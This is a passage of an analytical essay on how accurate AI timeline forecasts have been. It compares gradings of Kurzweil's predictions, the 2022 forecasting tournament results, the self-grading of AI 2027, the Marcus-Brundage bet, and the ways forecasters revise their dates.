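Those six may not have spoken for their field. In an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, 63 people gave a median estimate of fifty years, longer than the medians in most surveys since 2005. The questionnaire apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the figure is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the field expected AI soon. In more recent data, surveys also give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, by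 a median of 18 years. People with exciting predictions are more likely to announce them, and writers are more likely to quote them, so a list of famous failures exaggerates how wrong the field has been.

### Grading Kurzweil

Nearly all the predictions in the database concern one event, so they don't provide many independent results. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by contrast, made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and others for 2019, on subjects from keyboards to warfare.

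Ray Kurzweil has graded his own predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an early attempt, in which he rated 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) expanded the list to 147 and rated 127 as entirely or essentially correct, 17 as partially correct, and three as wrong.

Armstrong split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) gives the results for nine people who responded to his appeal and for a separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia. A later group judged the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists its verdicts. The programmer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners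 had cited as proof of his accuracy.

| Grader | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements, for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements | 30% |
| Later volunteers | 105 statements, for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, from Wikipedia | 7% |

Part of the difference comes from how generously each grader reads the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this as correct because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and wear iPods as pins. He also forgives a delay of a few years because he says he was predicting decades, not exact years. Armstrong also gave Kurzweil two extra years, but told his volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Luu reads every prediction as written and counts a near miss as a miss.

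The figures also measure different things. The volunteers' percentages are shares of all votes cast, not of predictions, and they include votes for "weakly true". Luu objects that volunteers judged whichever statements they liked, so adding up their votes doesn't show how many predictions came true. When he averaged the votes for each of the 105 statements about 2019, only three (3%) came out closest to "true", while 32 came out closest to "false". That 3% is near his own figure of 7% for a different list.

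Even the number of predictions is a matter of choice. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and then that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil gets one out of two if we count them separately, and none out of one if we count them as one prediction.

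A hit rate can't show skill unless we know how hard the predictions were. Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore difficulty, so a prediction as easy as "computers will get faster" would have counted as fully correct. Luu says that Kurzweil's hits were mostly safe bets, such as predicting that the economy wouldn't collapse, and that his bold predictions failed. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% on Luu's grading, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Kurzweil also didn't attach probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him or check his calibration.

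In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky is kinder to Kurzweil, rating him somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky also wanted a comparison with people who weren't famous for being right, so he had the research group Arb grade predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Of the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and that Arb could settle, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. On the ones Arb considered difficult, Clarke got 58% right and Heinlein 6%.

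Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for a good score. Luu replies that Karnofsky keeps rounding in the futurists' favour, for instance by leaving out near misses. Arb put Asimov's near misses and ambiguous predictions into one group of 14, and counting them all as wrong lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%. Either way, Karnofsky argues only that governments and the public should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously if they have even the hit rate of a careless novelist. That might justify some preparation, but it wouldn't show which decade to prepare for.

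Luu's best argument is about how Kurzweil got life expectancy wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual growth at about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of speeding up. Kurzweil had rounded the figure up and then assumed that growth would accelerate because it did in his theory. This counts against applying one law to everything, but much less against extending a carefully measured trend, although the critics of *AI 2027* found a similar assumption of acceleration in that forecast.

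### Sceptics who were wrong

People who say that something can't be done, or won't be done for a very long time, are also making predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) therefore examines Dreyfus's criticism of AI as a prediction, alongside Kurzweil's predictions.

Some sceptical predictions have been badly wrong. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Also in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that a computer might need a hundred years or more to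 beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later.

Two more recent misses were estimates that proved too low, not claims that something was out of reach. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well enough for gold. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one. Greenblatt's forecast of how much AI would speed up progress in 2026 also looks too low, because METR's figure for Anthropic is higher, though that figure is uncertain.

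Hofstadter's mistake also shows why such failures don't automatically support early dates for AGI. He was wrong about when machines would master chess because he was wrong about what chess requires. Deep Blue's win taught people that chess was easier than they had thought, not that general intelligence was close. A sceptic whose prediction about one task fails should be less confident about the next. How much that should bring forward a date for AGI depends on whether the system's method carries over to other work.

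Sceptics' mistakes are more fun to quote, which doesn't show that sceptics are wrong more often. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images convincing enough to make people think the caller was in the room. Everyone who doubted this was right, but nobody collects their remarks. Luu looked briefly at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

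The remedy for both sides is to publish dated predictions and grade them publicly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began grading predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that he had published a year earlier, with dates running to 2050. Readers can check his list every January, but they can't check the data behind Maes's talk.

### What a run of failures proves

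Until an event happens for the first time, every prediction of it whose date has passed is wrong, whether the event is a day or a thousand years away. This was true of powered flight on 16 December 1903, and the Wright brothers flew the next day.

Suppose one person thinks AGI will arrive in 2035 and another thinks it will arrive in 2200. Both views imply that Simon's prediction for 1985 would fail, so its failure is not evidence for one over the other. If twice as many people had predicted 1985, there would be twice as many failures to quote, but that would not mean AGI was further away.

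The decades of waiting count as evidence, and Davidson's formula already accounts for them. This evidence would be just as strong if nobody had made a prediction, so anyone who lowers their estimate because of the wait, and lowers it again because predictions failed during it, has counted the same evidence twice.

The failures do count against the method that produced them. Suppose a method gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date. The date passes without AGI, the method gives 80% for a new date, and this happens three times. If the method were sound, the chance of three misses in a row would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If its dates were right only 10% of the time, the chance would be 73%. The misses favour the second possibility by about ninety to one, so it would be foolish to trust the method's fourth date.

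Rejecting a forecasting method removes one reason for expecting AGI soon, but it doesn't make the opposite prediction true. The forecaster still has whatever other evidence there is. Someone who relied entirely on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns might fall back on a base rate such as Davidson's, which is low for the next ten years but far from zero for the century.

It also matters which method failed. Armstrong and Sotala list a prediction Good made in 1962 among those based only on the predictor's feelings. If he made his later forecast the same way, its failure is a reason to distrust hunches, including those of brilliant people and sceptics. It has little bearing on forecasts that extend METR's measurements, because that method isn't the one that failed in 1985 or 2000. But METR published its first time horizons in 2025, so the method has no record of getting distant dates right.

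## Whether short-run accuracy supports long-run forecasts

Nobody has a record of getting distant AI dates right, so forecasters instead predict test scores, prices and revenues a year or two ahead and let other people check the results. Repeated success at this might be a reason to believe someone's forecast about 2040, but the skill may not carry over to forecasts that far ahead. Forecasters who disagree about 2040 may also have made the same predictions about next year, in which case their short-run accuracy doesn't help us choose between them.

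### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to link short-run forecasts to long-run ones in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually well over short periods, mostly on politics and economics. The term comes from Philip Tetlock, who helped organize the tournament. The other 89 participants were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

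Participants answered some questions that would resolve within two or three years and others that ran to 2100, such as how likely AI was to cause human extinction. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

The organizers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to do the same. Researchers have tested the method on questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

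Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers works less well when the evidence is thin. Suppose everybody else puts a risk at 3%, and one careful forecaster finds a good reason to put it at 20%. If she expects the others to miss that reason, she will earn more by answering 3%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes extra effort brings people closer to the truth, which they doubt for extinction by AI. It also assumes that people have no easier way to predict the others' answers. Now that the institute has published the 2022 medians, anyone in a similar tournament can aim for those numbers.

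Participants could earn money by persuading others, but the two groups did not converge. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. The tournament's report says that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

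Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect what participants believed before the tournament, because there was so little evidence that could change their minds. That seems right for the extinction forecasts, but the tournament also asked about near-term events, and some of those outcomes are now known.

### What happened to the near-term questions

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI test results, and the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

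| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups had expected slower progress. They had stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

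Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that result favours the experts' view. For the Olympiad the factor is 3.7. Multiplying all four factors gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent, but all four reflect language models improving faster than people expected. If they were counted as a single piece of evidence, the factor would be between two and four.

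The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they can seem insightful or overoptimistic depending on how fast a technology advances. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

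The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks, and found that they didn't. All the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on the near-term questions therefore can't settle whether to believe 3% or 0.38%. However, the scores cover subjects as different as hydrogen and bioweapons, so skill at forecasting AI in particular might still correlate with a particular view of AI risk. There are only four AI test results, all pointing the same way, which is too few to test this.

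Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

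Good short-run scores are not a reliable sign that a method can forecast superintelligence. A forecaster who predicted every year that nothing would change would have been right about superintelligence every year since 1956, and would keep scoring well until the year it arrives, if it ever does. Extending the trend is better in this respect because it can at least predict something new, but it would also miss a sudden acceleration or a sudden stop.

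### The expert panel

The institute now also runs a standing panel, LEAP, which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it.

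FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, is the clearest case. Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

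The errors were smaller outside the tests. Most panellists expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters said AI wouldn't yet have much effect on employment or the economy as a whole, and Todd thinks they were right.

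Todd isn't a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and results like these make his argument look better. Still, he lists his own misses, and his explanation for them is believable. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old and the new. Those predictions were too low because the faster rate continued.

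He also reports a long-run forecast from a December 2024 survey, in which more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI model produced what seems to be a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, although mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

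A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, so the result doesn't prove the researchers wrong. It does suggest that their distant dates for mathematics came from a poor understanding of what was holding AI back. Their dates for AGI may have the same fault, but they may not if the researchers instead misjudged what mathematics requires, as Hofstadter did with chess.

### AI 2027 graded by the people who wrote it

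Most of these forecasts are single numbers, but *AI 2027* describes events month by month, which makes it easier to prove wrong. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is unlikely.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a pace. If an event that the scenario places ten months after publication takes twenty, the pace is 50%. The group put the overall pace at about 65% for the predictions it could measure and judged that most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late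 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group averaged within each category first, so that computing wouldn't dominate, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the group's choice of method did not inflate its grade.

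Some of the individual grades also took judgement:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, up from 72%, so it rose 2.5 points instead of 13.
- METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the expected pace if one compares it with a typical run of the group's model in which events go as fast as in *AI 2027*. Compared with the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66.
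- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, and the scenario had companies reaching that in June.
- AI's contribution to the speed of AI research did very badly. One of the group explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score, 17%, came mostly from a change of mind about how much AI had been helping when the scenario came out.

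An outsider might well have graded the time horizon against the published curve, on the principle that forecasters should be judged on what they published. An outsider might also have given no credit for predictions that were already true in April 2025, such as the one that companies write a document setting out how a model should behave. The group admitted that this was an easy prediction.

AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. This is higher than the February grade, but the two aren't comparable because the group changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also split the prediction about AI's help with research into two. There may be good reasons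 for removing old predictions, but doing so changes what the grade measures. The biggest miss on the new list was public concern about AI, which had barely moved in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The group wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, and an independent grader's job is to resolve that kind of doubt.

The group also conceded that parts of its scenario for mid-2026 were wrong. It had expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority, but neither seemed to have happened. The leading American companies were also less secure than in the scenario.

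Even with these faults, 75% is a good result for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he looked at. But it doesn't test the part people argue about, because up to the middle of 2026 *AI 2027* mostly describes companies making better models, spending more and earning more. Someone could have predicted all of that and still thought that progress would slow down once the easy gains ran out. The group's method of converting a pace into a date assumes that events are following the scenario more slowly, so it works only if the later parts of the scenario are right as well.

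METR's assessment of Anthropic in November was the first serious evidence about those chapters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read it as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. The group's own forecasting model had failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The result would favor a rival model that had given it 20% over theirs by at least five to one.

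Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Discarding the histories that didn't match is reasonable if the model is sound. But the figure was a surprise, which is a reason to doubt the model, and the few histories that survive may have matched the figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave somewhat later dates, between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

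Within a year, the group judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then at about 75%, and then that they were five months ahead of the scenario on the measure most important to its story. Naam, looking at the length of the jobs that AI completes inside OpenAI, thinks the scenario is far too fast and gets further ahead of reality every month. These assessments differ because they use different measures, and *AI 2027* didn't say in advance which should count most.

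### When both sides predict the same thing

A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows the difficulty more clearly than any of the gradings. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions from 421 people around the start of the year. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

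| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
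| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These are impressive forecasts, especially for FrontierMath, but people who expect AGI soon don't deserve more credit for them than others. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and found the two groups about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance.

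People with later dates may expect AI's test scores to rise just as fast as people with earlier dates do, but think the scores are weaker evidence of when AI can do people's jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think we can learn from benchmarks.

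A correct prediction about a benchmark supports a long-run forecast only if the rival forecast implied a different result. If Lifland and Erdil would both have predicted 40% on FrontierMath, then the actual score of 40.7% is no evidence about which of them is right about AGI. The score does show that sceptics who said in 2024 that AI progress was about to hit a wall were wrong, but those who said that test scores wouldn't turn into useful work could still be right.

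The survey included very few committed sceptics, since only one respondent in ten expected human-level machines after 2040. It therefore compares people who expect AGI soon with people who mostly expect it fairly soon. A fairer comparison would include many more sceptics like Erdil.

Accuracy in one year doesn't guarantee accuracy in the next, either. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year ahead, and a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

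Revenue may distinguish the two views better than test scores, because customers pay for usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports his claim, except that revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, faster than even its enthusiastic respondents expected. But revenue is only a rough guide to AGI, because a company could earn hundreds of billions from a tool that helps every programmer in the world and can't replace any of them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between performance on tidy tests and on messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

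### Conditional trees

Forecasters could choose near-term questions whose answers would change their long-run forecasts, rather than whichever questions are easy to score. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for this called conditional trees. A forecaster starts with a distant event, proposes a near-term question, and estimates the chance of the event twice, first assuming the answer is yes and then assuming it is no. The question is more useful the further apart the two estimates are.

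Suppose she gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2040. One candidate question is whether an AI will set another record on a mathematics test next year, which she thinks is 95% likely. A yes would raise her 40% to 41% and a no would cut it to 21%, so the answer would change her estimate by only about two points on average. Another candidate is whether, by the end of 2028, AI will reliably complete month-long projects inside ordinary companies. Here are her estimates and a sceptic's.

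| | Milestone by end of 2028 | Superintelligence by 2040 if yes | Superintelligence by 2040 if no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

Either answer would move the forecaster's estimate by 20 points, ten times as much as the mathematics record. The answer would also be evidence about who is right. A yes would favour her over the sceptic by 2.5 to one (50/20), and a no would favour the sceptic by 1.6 to one (80/50). The questions form a tree because each answer can lead to another question. If AI reaches the milestone, the two might next ask whether it will be running most AI research by 2030.

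The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament already disagree in this way on one question, whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (99/91), because both groups expect a no. The resolution criterion is clear, though it depends on one man's judgement.

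Sarma and colleagues also want conditional questions, but to make forecasts more useful to officials. They say officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because a plain probability doesn't show whether their actions would change it. They suggest asking how a timeline would shift under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

A tree can't supply a base rate. The table's 2040 columns are still judgements about superintelligence that nobody can score for years. If the milestone arrives and the sceptic moves from 10% to 30% while the forecaster moves from 40% to 60%, they remain 30 points apart. But they will have agreed, before knowing the answer, on what each of them has to concede.

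### A bet on ten tasks

A public bet requires a similar agreement. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under their published terms, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

Ordinary adults can do, or almost do, four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning a new video game within hours. Others require professional skill, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or producing 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-standard books and Oscar-standard screenplays, and making Nobel-standard discoveries, all with little or no human help. Using ten completely separate systems doesn't count, though some tailoring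 to each task is allowed. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds Brundage would break even with a 91% chance of winning (10/11), a very confident forecast for three years ahead. As Marcus has asked readers to note, the odds are weak evidence of what he believes, because he would take them even if he thought he would probably lose. They are also weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they seem. Both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity.

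Marcus has kept making forecasts, including one recorded in *2025 in AI predictions* that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. About eighteen months into the bet, he estimated in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that AI could do no more than two.

That is one bettor's count, and the judges may not share it. "Oscar-caliber" is a matter of taste, and someone has to decide how many small mistakes a film summary may contain. The mathematics that Todd describes came after Marcus's count. It could bear on the task about discoveries if the judges accept a proof as a scientific discovery and agree that people contributed little to it. Marcus and Brundage gave the judges considerable freedom, including months to deliberate. They have also since eased the task of converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.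 AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers, but only on proofs that build mostly on mathematics already in that form.

The bet is a better test than most benchmarks because the two men expected different results and agreed beforehand that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. It is still a coarse test, because Marcus would win with either seven tasks completed or none, though seven should worry anyone who expects AGI to take fifty years. If Brundage loses, the result will count heavily against anyone who was 91% sure of eight tasks by 2027, but hardly at all against a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and would have bet on Marcus's side.

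## Revised dates and changing definitions

Marcus and Brundage have fixed their deadline, but most forecasters publish a new date whenever they change their minds. Sceptics complain that a date that keeps moving can never be wrong, and forecasters answer that anyone who learns something relevant should revise it. Some forecasters' revisions only keep their predictions from being wrong, while others' reflect new information, and readers can often find out which kind they are looking at.

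### A date that is always 13.5 years away

As with the 3% hazard rate discussed earlier, a forecaster who believes in a constant rate of 5% a year keeps moving the even-odds date back without changing their mind, because at that rate the date is always 13.5 years away.

Postponing a predicted date therefore doesn't by itself prove that a forecaster is evading refutation, but the forecast can still lose support. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance of thirty years without it is 21% (0.95³⁰). Under a rival forecast of 1% a year, that chance is 74%, so thirty years without superintelligence would favour the rival forecast by about 3.4 to one.

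Another forecaster, who found both rates equally believable in 1996, would have had an even-odds date about 28 years away. After thirty years without superintelligence, they should put only 22% on the higher rate, and their even-odds date should be about 48 years away. The date should have moved later by more than the thirty years that passed, for the same reason that Davidson's probability falls with each year of failure. By that standard, the first forecaster moved the date too little.

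### Two tests of a revision

People who expect to be more confident next year should be more confident now. A sound forecaster's revisions should therefore be unpredictable to anyone who knows only what the forecaster knew.

A forecaster should not expect the probability of arrival by a fixed deadline to change on average, though this rule does not apply to the even-odds date. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 40%. After a year without it, the chance for the same deadline drops to 37%. This drop is balanced by the 5% chance that superintelligence would arrive during the year and raise the figure to 100%, since 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 37% = 40%. Small moves towards later dates are therefore normal. A run of moves is suspicious when the passing years don't explain it and outsiders could have predicted it.

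Large swings in a forecast are suspicious too. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if someone starts at probability *p* and updates correctly, the squares of all the later changes add up, on average, to at most *p*(1 − *p*). For a forecaster who starts at 40%, that limit is 0.24. Going from 40% to 70% and back twice gives a total of 0.36. A good forecaster can exceed the limit on one question, but someone who does so on question after question is overreacting to news.

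A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast of automated coding less uncertain. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". Uncertainty could still rise in a particular year, especially if AI seemed further off, because the probability would then spread over more years.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably keep a theory that had made a wrong prediction, as long as their repairs to it predicted something new. When Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, they supposed an unseen planet was pulling on it and worked out where to look. They found Neptune there in 1846. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs led to discoveries like this, and degenerating if they only explained away past failures.

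A new prediction can also fail. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the calculations that predicted Neptune, tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, but at least people knew where to look. A forecaster who moves a date should similarly say what we ought to see before the new date.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The *AI 2027* forecasters have documented their revisions more fully than most. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI back to 2018, with sources or reasons for most of the changes. Some early entries are dates for other milestones, such as a "point of no return", so the table starts in 2024. The group now uses "AGI" for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work.

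| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave AI of this kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

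Newspapers made the change in 2025 look bigger than it was. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (January 2026) repeated a *Guardian* report that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for AI coding by itself from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034. But 2027 had been the year the group thought most likely, which comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The newspapers compared that year with the output of a new model, run with Lifland's numbers instead of Kokotajlo's.

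The group deserves some of the blame, because it put a year in the title and, as it admits, hadn't published its old medians very prominently. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Kokotajlo's median moved later four times between January 2025 and January 2026, by about three and a half years in total. The passing of one year explains only a small part of that. But that spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This revision shows that Kokotajlo's date does not always recede, and it is evidence that the two men were not just putting off the date when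 they could be proved wrong.

The swings are harder to defend. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the same pattern across the field. Forecast timelines shortened in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and by the end of the year they were longer than before those models came out. He asks whether this was anything more than a change of mood. Augenblick and Rabin's limit could help answer that, but only if forecasters regularly published a probability for the same fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and not just their medians.

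The revisions of November 2026 may also have been predictable. thezvi says that many of them look like "people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months. In April, the AI Futures Project had noted that some company researchers expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the group did, but had given this little weight. Todd finds that assuming that what company leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen would have worked well. But nobody knew in advance that this rule would work, and it covers only eighteen months of forecasts. There were also good reasons to discount what company leaders said. Marcus points out that Elon Musk had promised AGI by 2025.

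### Whether the new dates came with new predictions

The April update gave separate reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group considers this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

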